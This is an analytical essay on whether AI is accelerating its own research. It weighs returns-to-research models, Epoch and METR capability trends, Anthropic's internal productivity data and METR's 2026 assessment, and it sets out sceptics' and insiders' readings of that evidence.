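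### A large speed-up without an explosion

Full automation could make progress much faster as soon as it arrives, whether or not progress keeps accelerating afterwards. Forethought estimates that chips that can train a frontier model can also run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and later models could run in millions of copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that so many extra researchers might cut that to a month or two.

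The jump could be smaller at first. Early automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people. The speed-up would arrive more gradually, as better software reduced the computation needed.

The following table shows how much r matters after a first doubling that takes 30 days, assuming that λ is 1 and the number of chips stays fixed.

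| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Improvement after one year | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 13-fold | 84 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 47-fold | 4.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 4,600-fold | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | Infinite after 275 days | 6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Infinite after 102 days | 3 months |

Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 for r therefore corresponds to times from 84 years to three months. The estimates of r are far too uncertain to support a confident forecast in either direction.

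With an r of 0.7 there is no explosion, but software still improves much faster in the first year than it did before automation. The first five doublings take 30, 40, 54, 73 and 98 days. By the end of the year, software has improved as much as it would have in almost three years at the old pace of one doubling every six months. After about 15 months the next doubling again takes six months, and in the second year software improves only fourfold, the same as in a year before automation.

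Crowding among researchers slows the fade. With the λ of 0.39 from the chess data and the same r of 0.7, each doubling takes only 12% longer than the last, and the first year brings an improvement of about 235-fold instead of 47-fold. This is because progress depends less on growth in the number of AI researchers, which can't keep up with the growing difficulty. But crowding also makes the initial jump smaller. A thousand times as many researchers would speed up research only 15-fold, so the first doubling might well take longer than 30 days.

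Even if r starts above 1, Eth and Davidson expect it to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do. They think an explosion is more likely if full automation comes early, because more of the easy improvements would still be available.

Progress could also become dangerously fast without a lasting acceleration. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster but leaves the shape of the curve of progress unchanged. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade did before, and companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability.

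## Whether AI progress is already accelerating

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes most of the company's code and runs many of its experiments, so the argument from steady growth has a new test case. If better AI speeds up AI research, AI capabilities should improve at an increasing rate. Measured progress has sped up twice, first in 2024 and again, at Anthropic, from late 2025. The first speed-up came before AI could do much research. The second may be AI speeding up its own development, but most of the evidence for that is secret.

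### The speed-up of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 37 benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces it, found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase in pace of about 90%.

A straight line on this index already means exponential growth, because each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, according to the data that Cunningham and colleagues use. The best models now gain as much each year as they would from a tenfold increase in training compute, compared with about a 3.4-fold increase before April 2024. The earlier figure is not very reliable, because Epoch's scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

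METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, shows a similar change. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark put the doubling time at about four months, down from seven. In their examples, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. But the trend depends a lot on which models one compares. The horizon grew about 22-fold between the first two models and only eightfold between the second and third, so these examples alone would suggest a slowdown.

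The time horizon is also a poor measure of progress since then. The writer Benjamin Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the longest task in METR's test takes a person about 30 hours. METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. If later models improve twice as fast, the test can hardly detect it.

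The 2024 speed-up coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Useful coding agents came later. Anthropic launched Claude Code, which can write and run code by itself, in February 2025. Until then, Claude had written only a few percent of the company's code, and the amount of code per engineer had not changed since 2021. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 study which found that AI made programmers less productive. Progress probably sped up because people found better ways to train models, with little help from AI systems doing research.

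A speed-up of this kind may not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the horizon will grow more slowly again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a training budget that triples every year, and spending on it grows thirtyfold a year, its share reaches 10% after one year and 100% after two. From then on, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget.

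The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Most benchmarks that cover enough years test programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### How much of the work AI does

According to AI companies' own figures, AI has taken over much more of their work since early 2025. The figures in the table come from Anthropic.

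| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | A few percent before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1× | 8× in spring 2026 |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |
| How much Claude sped up a small training program | 3× in May 2025 | 52× in April 2026 |
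| How often Claude chose a better next step than the researcher | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 |

The 52-fold speed-up is impressive, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But Anthropic had fixed the goal in advance and a program could check the result, so this is the kind of research that should be easiest for AI.

The last row, the only one about judgment, is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, then had another copy of Claude decide whose suggestion was better. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that newer models choose better than older ones, but it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than researchers in general.

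Cunningham and colleagues quote a more dramatic number from OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can grow that much only if it starts at 1% or less, so the figure reflects how new this use of AI is much more than how much it contributes.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, and Favaro and Clark say the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what could have produced the eightfold rise. One possibility is that coding has become at least 23 times faster, but more code is of limited use without other work, so researchers spend much of the time they save on that other work. The other is that coding has sped up much less, but additional code is very valuable. Both would produce the same amount of code,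 so the eightfold rise can't show which is correct.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research employees in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, because of how the company framed the questions, and because people are bad at estimating such gains. Todd cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimated that the true gain was closer to 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, Todd estimates that this gain would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

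### A second speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for dramatic acceleration. It is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version of this report was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was that progress was just under two times as fast. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

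METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for about 11 weeks, until late October, and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

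METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. That is about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The August statement and the November finding therefore differ less than they seem to. Ajeya Cotra (2026) nevertheless reads the report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

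Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. The estimate is much better evidence than a company's claim about itself, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about the causes of the speed-up.

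The result also depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. When the unreleased models are included, a single jump no longer fits, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic's index may also measure something different from Epoch's. Todd found that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates of its score on Epoch's index put it roughly on trend. He guessed that Anthropic's version contains more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. A reader replied that the outside estimates were conversions of Anthropic's own scores, and so not an independent check. NDTV's *Anthropic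 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR also limits its conclusion to "well specified tasks".

If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than two. Cotra works this out in three steps:

1. Capabilities improve through better software and through more training computing. If only software progress has sped up, it must have more than doubled. If the two used to contribute equally, for example, software progress must now be three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
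2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments. If both matter equally, multiplying the work by four only doubles progress. A two- to threefold speed-up therefore needs four to nine times as much work.
3. Because ideas get harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for the current figure is about tenfold.

Employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate. The match gives her estimate some support, but two rough numbers can agree by luck. If work mattered half as much as experiments, the second step alone would require an 8- to 27-fold increase.

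### Growing budgets and hidden feedback

AI progress can accelerate without any feedback loop. Suppose the returns to research, r, are 1, and software efficiency triples every year because research effort does. Investors then put in more money, and effort starts growing sixfold a year. Efficiency growth also moves towards sixfold a year, which is about 63% faster on a logarithmic scale, even if AI contributes nothing to the research. Progress slows again when the money stops growing so fast.

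When a single model such as Mythos Preview jumps ahead on the ECI, it is hard to rule out a larger training run as the cause. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. Five times as much training compute would add around 10 points to the ECI, or eight months of progress at the pace since 2024. At the time of writing, Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was a more likely explanation for the jump than AI feedback.

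METR's finding on training computing makes this explanation less likely for the whole year since October 2025. But money also pays for experiments and staff, and Anthropic had plenty of it. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it 81-fold in a year. According to 80,000 Hours, METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted so long. That is reasonable, because the boost from a single breakthrough should fade. But sustained growth in experiments would be harder to rule out as a cause, and most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of AI's share is redacted.

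Feedback can also be present when the trend doesn't bend. The same company needs research effort to triple every year to keep its pace. If its staff and chips only double research effort each year, progress should slow down. But if AI also makes them 1.5 times as productive each year, effort still triples. The graph stays straight, and someone who looked only at it would conclude that AI had made no difference, even though after four years AI has multiplied research effort fivefold.

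Growth in training compute and software efficiency can account for Epoch's trend since April 2024 without any special contribution from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold. Using their conversion to ECI points, that adds up to about 17 points a year, close to the 15 that Epoch measured. But AI may have contributed to the threefold growth in efficiency, and the graph can't show how much.

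Separating these cases requires knowing what would have happened with different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest controlled experiments and a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers may also guess badly, but their estimates would at least address how progress depends on inputs.

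### What each point on the index would have to add

Two months before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop was strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They follow one improvement around it:

- A 1% improvement in software efficiency adds 0.065 points to the ECI.
- Each point raises research effort by x%.
- A 1% rise in research effort eventually improves efficiency by r%, and they take r to be 1.

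The original 1% improvement therefore leads to a further improvement of 0.065 × x × 1%. For progress to accelerate by itself, this has to be more than 1%, so x has to be above 1/0.065, or about 15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15%.

For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues then use the staff's claim of a fourfold gain, though the staff made it about Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

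ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% a point. To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be almost 12-fold.

The comparison depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 because they assume that software efficiency, staff and experimental computing all tripled each year. The estimates of efficiency growth that they list range much more widely, and each implies a different threshold if research effort still triples:

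| Growth in software efficiency per year | r | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% | About 790-fold |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.1 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |

A fourfold gain would already be enough with the highest estimate. The r of 1.9 that Ho and Whitfill found for language models would also be enough. We therefore can't conclude from the calculation that the loop is too weak.

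However, 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and they point out that people's work is only one part of research effort. If that work counts for a third, a fourfold gain in people's output raises total effort just 1.6-fold, which works out to 3% per point. Greenblatt estimates a 1.6-fold gain in people's output, which also gives 3% per point, even if research effort depends only on their work.

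Another weakness is that the model treats better software and more computing power for training as interchangeable, although some methods help only in large models. It also assumes that AI labour raises progress in the same way as human labour and experiments did in the past. In a separate note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

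There is some reason to expect each further point of AI capability to help researchers more than the last. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models were useless for doing research. An AI that can finish a whole task saves more time than one that only suggests the next line. OpenAI's growing use of AI for coding suggests its researchers find newer models much more useful than older ones.

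The newer self-reports don't yet show such a rise. Between March and October 2026, Anthropic employees' estimates of their own gains went from about 4-fold to 12-fold. If the company's index normally rises by 15 points a year, as Epoch's does, then at 1.9 times that pace it rose by about 17 points in those seven months. A threefold increase over 17 points is about 7% a point, slightly less than the earlier 9%, but the polls and the two indices aren't strictly comparable, so the difference means little. Employees can report much larger gains simply because the models have gained many points, even if each point adds no more than it used to.

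By this measure, Anthropic could have doubled its pace without reaching self-sustaining acceleration. Self-sustaining acceleration depends on r and the gain per point, and METR's headline figure measures neither.

### How sceptics and insiders read the evidence

In September, the futurist Ramez Naam argued against runaway self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. After METR's report, he compared forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete with data from everyday research inside OpenAI and Google, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google observed. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very fast progress, are more than 100 times as long as those either company observed.

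This is strong evidence that benchmark tasks are much easier than real research. But a constant gap wouldn't count against an acceleration. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap means only that performance in real work is about 20 months behind the benchmarks. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did. Four months at one company is limited evidence, though, and employees may give better models messier tasks, which would hold the measured horizon down. His data also don't cover Anthropic.

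Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models are improving themselves but expects "lossy" self-improvement, in which friction uses up a growing share of the gains. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He argues that agents are good at improving one number at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He recalls that AutoML, software that searches for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

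Lambert also doubts that companies can make use of ever more agents. A researcher may get a lot done with three or four of them, and a few people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Similar models tend to produce similar solutions. Even if agents managed each other, people would still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing.

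His first point fits METR's findings well, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and, by McCandlish's summary, thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. His second point is harder to reconcile with them, because if additional AI labour were already adding little, Anthropic should not have been able to keep up a doubled pace for a year. METR also reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but most of the analysis behind this is redacted.

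Favaro and Clark answer the objection about judgment by arguing that most AI progress comes from routine work. Researchers make a model larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. So even if Claude never learned to choose good research questions, each person could direct far more work than before. That would explain a large speed-up but not, by itself, a lasting acceleration, because the people who choose the questions would eventually become the bottleneck, as in the model of late gains from automation.

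Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reaches the opposite conclusion to Naam and Lambert. In an essay of 12 September, he argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His view is worth taking seriously because he can see the evidence that Anthropic has kept secret. He may also have had a financial motive, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors may like to hear that its models improve themselves. That motive fits less well with his call to slow down.

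METR's report changed the minds of several forecasters with no such stake in Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that is excellent at it, now expects very rapid progress soon and wants a pause, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. A year of visibly faster progress before full automation is roughly the kind of warning he had predicted. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to a few points on a graph, since small changes in the estimated acceleration can move a forecast by years.

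In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) says he thinks the METR report is strong evidence that companies will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.
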